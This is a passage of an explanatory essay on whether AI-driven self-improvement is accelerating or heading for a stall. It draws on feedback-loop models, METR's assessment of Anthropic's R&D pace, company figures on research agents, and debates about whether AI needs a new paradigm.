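Most of these limits are based on a fixed supply of chips, but revenue from better AI can buy more. Cunningham and colleagues add two economic channels to the research loop. In the first, revenue buys chips and data for training, which directly improves the next model. In the second, revenue buys chips for experiments and for running research agents, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when the strengths of the research loop and both economic channels add up to more than 1.

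The first channel does not require better algorithms. The earlier estimate was that capability rises by 6.5 points for each *e*-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, buying training chips could sustain acceleration by itself if each extra point raised a company's budget by more than about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 8 per cent per point, which gives a strength of about 0.5.

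Adding that to the research loop's 0.56 would bring the total just above 1. With the more cautious figure of 0.19, the total would be about 0.7. Neither total includes the revenue spent on research chips. These sums are very rough. They attribute all the growth in revenue to better models, although some of it came from customers adopting existing AI. Companies also fund most of their spending with outside investment, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as revenue.

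The economic loops are also slower, because a company can use a better algorithm at once but has to wait for new data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The loops also depend on broad capability, since most customers don't pay for an AI's skill at optimising AI. If progress stayed narrow, revenue might not grow fast enough to relieve the shortage of chips.

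AI could also relieve it by improving the chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed the general theory of connected feedback loops that Cunningham and colleagues use. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow research.

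### Improvements shared between companies

A company's research can also benefit from its competitors' progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models companies that learn from each other through publications, shared software, recruitment and access to the same AI models. The whole group can sustain an acceleration even if no company could do so alone.

Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit at one company leads to further improvements worth 0.6 units there and 0.5 units at a competitor, and vice versa. Neither company could sustain the process alone, because each round of improvements would be only 0.6 times as large as the last. But across both companies, the original improvement leads to 1.1 units in the next round and 1.21 in the one after, and the rounds keep growing. If secrecy cut the transfer from 0.5 to 0.3, each round would instead be 10 per cent smaller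 than the last.

Burtsev's result is mathematical, and nobody has measured how much improvement passes between AI companies. Adding the shared gains to the estimate of 0.56 would also count some of them twice, because that estimate uses efficiency growth across many developers' models, which already includes some of what they learned from each other.

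## What measurements inside AI companies show

If self-improvement has already stalled, progress should be slowing at the companies that rely most on AI for their research. Until late 2026, outsiders could judge the pace of progress only from public benchmarks and the companies' own statements. METR then spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

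### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

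The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
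| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one. None of the estimates shows a slowdown, although the lowest is close to no change. METR offers two possible explanations for why the estimate that includes all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

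Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that these models don't fit the argument, which someone could make from public models alone, that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise progressed at its old rate.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI by itself still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

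In its assessment, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent stall, but outsiders cannot examine it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR said the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

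Bot Mutiny lists other details that affect how far readers can rely on METR's judgement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

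On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own figures were also close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

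### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a company also uses chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in this experimental compute is included. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing, chips for testing them become more valuable, and a sensible company will devote more chips to experiments.

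Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for labour and experimental compute, in which doubling both doubles a company's progress and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, 44 points of the 80 per cent that METR credits to AI come from AI's help with research labour and 36 from extra compute. The other 20 per cent remains unexplained.

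The split depends on how much extra compute a sensible company would buy at a given price. If extra compute gets more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it, the company will buy less, and AI's help with labour will account for more of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that this share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. One employee told METR that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code, which supports the idea that compute matters more than before.

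Both shares could be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have gained neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and 80 per cent is a fair estimate of AI's effect. But self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growth in outside inputs, so the 36 points from extra compute don't count towards it.

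A more basic objection is that the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by looking at each company's scores separately. The best score on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled.

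Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once and took the lead for a time, but the industry's best score did not speed up twice.

This fits METR's lower estimate for all developers and its view that other factors contributed in late 2025. METR's claim that AI now explains most of the acceleration relies on redacted evidence, so outsiders cannot use it to rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. Future scores could help distinguish the two explanations, because a one-off change in training would bend the line once and then leave it straight, while growing help from AI would keep making it steeper. One year of noisy scores is too little to show which is happening.

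### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a much more dramatic conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra first works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and training compute still grows at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.

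Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that the gain in labour is now about tenfold, as if every researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

If the gain stayed at tenfold, progress would fall back towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find, because the number of human researchers is growing no faster than before. AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra expects it to increase by more than that, since each better model should speed up research further. If the acceleration compounds this way, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

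The conclusion depends on gains compounding, which people who expect a stall dispute. METR's data show that progress sped up, but they do not show that each further gain in capability will raise research productivity by as much as the last.

The tenfold figure is uncertain too. If Anthropic tripled its experimental compute, as Tadepalli's argument suggests it might, a threefold gain in labour would be enough to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In that case the staff's twelvefold estimate would be far too high, which would not be surprising. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that one missing response had been counted as negative. Kwa also recalls a METR trial in which programmers, who had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made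 them about 20 per cent slower.

### Figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI has published the most detail on what its agents can and cannot do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

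| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | – | 25% |

Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. If the agent succeeds 23 per cent of the time, trying it first cuts the average time only from 3 hours to 2.8. At 46 per cent the average falls to 2.1 hours, and at 79 per cent to 1.1. Research therefore speeds up a lot where agents are reliable and hardly at all where they are not, so people spend a growing share of their time on the work that agents do unreliably.

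The rates describe tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Agents would probably fail more often on the work researchers kept for themselves. The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, enough to buy 16 hours of human work at the $150 an hour METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

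OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

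Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

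At the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find, because AI could then be doing a great deal of useful work that only keeps progress at its old rate. The index alone can't show how much AI contributes, whether progress is steady or accelerating.

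Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) emphasises how much more code the company's staff produce. Figures cited by Kwa put the amount merged per person at 2.5 times its earlier level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Yet in April 2026, when most of that increase had already happened, Anthropic said the effect of AI on its overall pace was "well short of" a lasting doubling. The gains were mainly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement, which Favaro and Clark also considered Claude's weak point.

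Code volume seems to be a particularly poor measure of progress. AI was writing most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, but only Anthropic's index showed a clear acceleration. This difference does not show that Anthropic's AI is better at research, because the companies use different indexes and may have changed their training methods at different times.

### What public models show, and why measuring gets harder

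Public models don't show a general stall either. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart listed four models from three companies at or near the top of the Epoch index, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on 166. In November, the newsletter reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best.

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. That is roughly 1.4 times the average of 14 points a year since September 2024. This slightly overstates the pace, because the period ends with a record score. Small differences on the index are unreliable because Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds results and changes its method.

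METR's own tests suggest that progress is more uneven. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

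In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, a normal part of METR's research. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

These results support the view that self-improvement could stall with gains limited to a few kinds of task. They also give reason to be cautious about METR's figure of two for Anthropic, which covers only well-specified tasks. A company could double its pace on those without getting any faster at producing models that choose good research problems. But a single set of tests cannot show whether judgement has stopped improving or is still improving from a lower starting point.

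Measuring progress is getting harder, partly because fewer questions with clear answers are still difficult for models. METR noted that models were scoring increasingly close to the maximum on the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index. New tasks must be longer, and METR needs people to attempt them to measure how long they take. If time horizons start at 40 hours and double every four months, they will reach 320 hours in a year. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks of that length would take 48,000 hours of work and cost $7.2 million at $150 an hour.

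The estimates are less certain when there are few human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculated METR's trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the length of task a model can do. The estimated speed could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

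### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

A company can double its pace without a self-sustaining loop. METR's figures give a rough estimate of the loop's strength, s, when combined with the multiplier 1/(1 − s) from Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6, which gives a strength of about 0.4. If the share was instead Tadepalli's 44 per cent, the pace without AI's help with labour would have been 1.5, and the strength is only about 0.2.

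Both values are well below the threshold of 1, between Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 and Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56. But the formula describes a loop that has had time to settle. A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a 1.6-fold increase on its way to much larger ones, so the same measurement could reflect either a lasting but limited boost or the first year of a runaway acceleration.

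Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold.

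AI companies spend revenue on chips, which speed up research whether or not AI gets better at research. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more training compute. The earlier estimate of about 0.5 for this loop assumed that revenue tripled every year. With revenue growing eightfold and the best score rising by 19 points a year, the same calculation gives about 0.7. That is probably too high, since much of the new revenue comes from customers adopting AI for the first time, and this growth cannot continue once most potential customers use AI.

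The clearest evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a speed-up that kept growing while staff, training compute and experimental compute grew no faster than before. If progress slowed whenever a company stopped adding chips, AI would be making chips more useful without removing the need for more of them. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no record of how much compute each company devotes to experiments.

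## What a new paradigm is, and the case that one is needed

A company can speed up for years by getting more out of one method, then slow down as further work on that method yields less. The third premise of the case for a stall is that only a new paradigm would then restore the returns. People in AI call almost anything a paradigm, from a network design to a way of selling software, so the term needs a definition precise enough that evidence could contradict the premise.

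### From Kuhn to Kurzweil

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that scientists treat as their model of which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. Most research then consists of solving puzzles within the paradigm. As results that don't fit it accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and eventually the field adopts a different one. This explains how a field can progress steadily for decades and still need a change of approach. Kuhn's account gives forecasters little to measure, however, because historians identify a revolution by what scientists did afterwards.

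In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) used "paradigm" for something easier to measure. He meant a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Such a method brings exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. Kurzweil counted chips as the fifth paradigm in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Computing speed for a given price doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth paradigm to continue the trend.

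In later work, Kurzweil drew each paradigm as an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. A series of overlapping S-curves can look like one smooth exponential. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert counts several such curves in language models: larger models up to GPT-4 in 2023, reasoning models by 2025, and now the use of AI to refine the whole development process. Anyone who extends the combined trend therefore assumes that new methods will keep arriving.

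### A working test

Researchers can compare a new method with an old one by measuring how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same performance, and how that ratio changes as performance rises.

- If the ratio stays the same, the new method saves a constant factor. It is an ordinary improvement.
- If the ratio keeps growing, the new method has a better exponent, so its returns fall more slowly.
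- If the old method can't reach that performance with any amount of compute, the new method has a higher ceiling.

By this test, a new paradigm changes the exponent or the ceiling. The choice of performance scale doesn't affect the result, because the test compares the compute needed to reach the same performance.

The next table shows why the distinction matters. With the published Chinchilla exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute. The other columns show the compute needed after an ordinary improvement that cuts training compute tenfold, and after a change that doubles the exponent.

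| Halvings of the reducible loss | Present method | Ten times cheaper | Exponent doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 8,300 | 830 | 91 |
| 3 | 760,000 | 76,000 | 870 |

At the first halving, the two improvements are almost equally good, but by the third, the one with the better exponent needs nearly 90 times fewer resources. Comparing them at a single scale therefore can't show which one has the better exponent.

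The Transformer passes the test. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over the older LSTM design grew as performance rose, though only in tiny models.

Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) are harder to classify. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster per year since they appeared, but this doesn't show faster growth per unit of compute, and it may partly reflect a one-off increase in RL compute. There is better evidence that they raise the ceiling on capability, because more reliable steps make much longer tasks possible. The case for calling them a new paradigm is therefore good for long tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker for work that only people can judge.

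The test is also too broad, as an example from RL shows. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of one training recipe just by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Taken literally, the test would count that change as a new paradigm.

Chinchilla is a borderline case of the same kind. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. Developers who followed this advice would use ten times the compute to train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. By the Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss caused by too little text would then take about 9,600 times the compute, compared with 91 times under the right balance of model size and text. DeepMind's correction greatly improved the exponent, which sets how fast this part of the loss falls as compute grows, but it didn't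 change the network or the way of training it.

The sensible conclusion is that DeepMind discovered an exponent the method already had. A fair test has to compare each method at its best. This makes the definition stricter but harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance how good the best version of a current method will be. Anyone who says AI needs a new paradigm is predicting that no recipe within the present one, including untried ones, will be good enough.

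### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling is already used up:

growth rate = r × (1 − level ÷ ceiling)

Here r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At level 10, growth has slowed by 10 per cent if the ceiling is 100 and by 1 per cent if it is 1,000. If the level originally doubled every 12 months, it now doubles every 13.3 months under the lower ceiling and every 12.1 months under the higher one. ErnestScribbler's recalculations of METR's time-horizon trend changed the doubling time by up to 10 per cent, so measurement error could easily hide the difference.

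The difference is obvious after a little over three years. By then the curve with the low ceiling has reached 50 and its growth rate has halved, while the other has reached 83 and its growth rate has fallen by only 8 per cent.

Lambert writes that the "bottom of every sigmoid [S-curve] feels like an exponential". Favaro and Clark observe that no capability they can measure has levelled off, which therefore rules out a ceiling that AI has already reached, but not one three or four doublings away. If an early sigmoid looks like an exponential, though, smooth exponential growth isn't evidence of an approaching ceiling either.

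### The complexity brake

Ten years after Kurzweil's essay, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that the next method might not arrive on time. They accepted that machines might one day surpass human abilities, but not by 2045, the date Kurzweil predicted. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to write that software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy it, or create something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain by 2045, science would have to speed up massively.

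Allen and Greaves thought science was more likely to slow down. The further researchers get in understanding intelligence, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, an effect they called the *complexity brake*. They added that major conceptual breakthroughs come unpredictably, so nobody can count on a new paradigm appearing whenever an old one stops yielding progress.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil also disputed that software lags behind hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at one standard planning problem, with faster chips contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Kurzweil estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, too few to describe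 every connection in the brain separately, and concluded that the brain's design must consist largely of simpler patterns repeated many times.

Neither argument is conclusive. One planning problem is a favourable example, since close to half of the algorithms in the broader study that Eth and Davidson cite hardly improved. A short description, such as a compressed computer program, can also be very hard to understand.

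Developers built language models from scratch, without the detailed theory of human thought that Allen and Greaves expected AI to need. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore did not hold AI back. Chatbots can now infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, which was Allen's example of the common sense that machines lacked.

The general idea may still apply to that other route. Lambert revives it for language models, which become more complicated to build with each generation even as AI gets better at every narrow task involved. Lambert's Interconnects essay quotes a summary of the argument citing a study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence. In an old blog post, *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to their use by the opposite side of the debate, because they measure how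 many people work in a field, not how fast it advances.

Chollet nevertheless reached a conclusion close to Allen's. He argued that progress in every field he knew seemed roughly linear since its foundation, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate instead of exploding. In the Jones model, a β above zero represents the complexity brake. METR found that the human effort needed for each gain stayed roughly constant in the NanoGPT speedrun, so the brake is not equally strong everywhere.

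### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made the best-known recent case for a new approach in November 2025. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies scaled up one recipe. The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and Sutskever doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

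Sutskever thinks models lack the ability to generalise, or to use what they have learned in situations unlike their training. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble the first, because developers train them on every problem they can collect and then generate more. Sutskever also suspects that companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind. This would help explain why a model with excellent scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

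Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start over models in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But evolution is a poor explanation for people's ability to learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. People still learn them from few examples and without a score for every attempt, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. He acknowledges that brain cells may do more computation than scientists think, in which case matching people would take more than a new learning method.

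Sutskever also discusses a smaller improvement, the *value function*, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest form of RL, a model that takes thousands of steps learns nothing until it receives a grade for the result. With a value function, it could learn much earlier that an approach was failing. Sutskever expects this to make RL more efficient, but says developers could get the same results without it, only more slowly. On the working test, that makes it an ordinary improvement. Better generalisation might be a new paradigm, but he declined to describe how he hopes to achieve it.

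A fair test of Sutskever's claim would measure how much practice a model needs to match a competent person on a kind of task that developers had kept out of training. He would be wrong if scaling up current methods reduced that amount to what a person needs, and the result would support him if benchmark scores kept rising while the practice needed barely changed.

After the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This is a narrower claim than a prediction that progress will stall. In the interview, he estimated that AI that learns as well as people was 5 to 20 years away.

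SSI has yet to show publicly that it has found the missing piece. In NVIDIA's (2026) July announcement of a partnership with SSI, Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and would increase its compute about tenfold. SSI had released no notable models or papers by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. NVIDIA's decision to invest after examining SSI's research is mildly encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a published result would be.

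### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models do not understand the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) explains why he considers large language models a dead end and why he left Meta to build *world models* at a new company, AMI Labs. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.

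LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about the physical world is much less predictable. Nobody can predict the movement of every leaf in a video, for example, so LeCun's own designs predict a simplified summary of a scene instead of every pixel. As evidence of the gap, he pointed out that no robot can do a task without training for it, and that no car can drive itself everywhere in all conditions (level 5), though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

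Sutskever's point about evolution weakens the driving example. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, so a teenager's ten hours of lessons come on top of years of seeing and hundreds of millions of years of evolution. LeCun and Sutskever also disagree about where the problem lies. LeCun grants that language models excel at mathematics and code, while Sutskever thinks that even there they learn far less efficiently than people.

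That disagreement matters for self-improvement because most AI research consists of code, mathematics and experiments on computers. If LeCun is right and Sutskever is wrong, a self-improvement loop could keep improving AI research without a world model, even while robots lagged behind. Gains would then be confined to some kinds of work, which is one form of stall.

A model built by present methods would refute LeCun if it could learn to drive in an unfamiliar city, or to control an unfamiliar household robot, after a few hours of practice. LeCun and his critics would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a present method, because many language models already train on images and video. If one of them succeeded, both sides could claim to be right.

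### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to human text as a starting point. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argue that AI will soon have learned most of what it can from human data, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over long periods. In an interview with Patel that September, Sutton said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He added that the model has no goal in the world against which to check its answers, and that it stops learning once developers release it.

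Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many people read it as an argument for scaling up language models. But Sutton counts the text these models learn from as human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent for learning purely by trial and error, because it beat an earlier version that had started from human games. But a computer can finish a game of Go quickly and at no risk. A system that learned medicine or management this way would wait far longer for each result, and its early mistakes would be harmful. Learning from human text lets a model avoid most of those mistakes.

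Reasoning models have also moved somewhat towards Sutton's position, because RL rewards them for results. They still start from imitation, and their training usually ends before anyone uses them. A model that started from human text would refute Sutton if it kept improving at an unfamiliar job for months, as a new employee does, and stayed ahead of systems that learned from experience alone as both received more compute. An agent that only kept notes would be an intermediate case, but if the notes improved it as much as retraining would, the end of training would be less of a limit than Sutton thinks.

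### Chollet on new tasks

Chollet's position has changed since the old blog post, and it is the easiest of the four to test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. He also published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few coloured grids, so memorised knowledge helps very little.

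Scaling barely helped either. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a far larger effort, solved about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent. It had trained on some of the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were new to it. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. By the working test, this is one of the clearest cases of a new method reaching a level that the old one had shown little sign of approaching.

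Chollet now puts more weight on efficiency. People adapt after a handful of examples and a little thought, whereas o3 wrote out enormous amounts of reasoning for each puzzle. His company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the examples. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version of the test, puts the solver into unfamiliar games without instructions and counts the actions it needs. If a general-purpose model that had not prepared for such games learned them in about as many actions as a person playing for the first time, that would refute the claim that present methods adapt too inefficiently.

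A high score alone would not be enough, because developers can generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and the test would then measure preparation rather than adaptation. Chollet has responded to progress by publishing new kinds of task. Any fixed test of novelty loses its value once developers have studied it, though critics can fairly complain that he keeps changing what counts as success.

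### The case for present methods

Those who expect present methods to suffice can accept that something is missing and argue that ordinary improvements will make up for it. If effective compute keeps growing about twelvefold a year, the reducible loss halves roughly every 22 months even if the scaling exponent never improves. A better exponent would reduce the compute needed for each gain, but steady progress doesn't require one as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

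Companies can also train models on each kind of work separately. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, told Patel in May 2025 that companies could automate white-collar work within about five years even if algorithms stopped improving, because collecting data on each job would be worth the cost. This approach is expensive, and it fails where nobody has the data. But AI companies know AI research better than any other field and have the most reason to train for it, so poor generalisation need not stop a self-improvement loop until the research requires something unlike anything in the training data.

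Forecasts of what AI can't do also have a poor record. In 2022, LeCun argued that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write it down. ChatGPT answered such questions correctly within about a year. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof first ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

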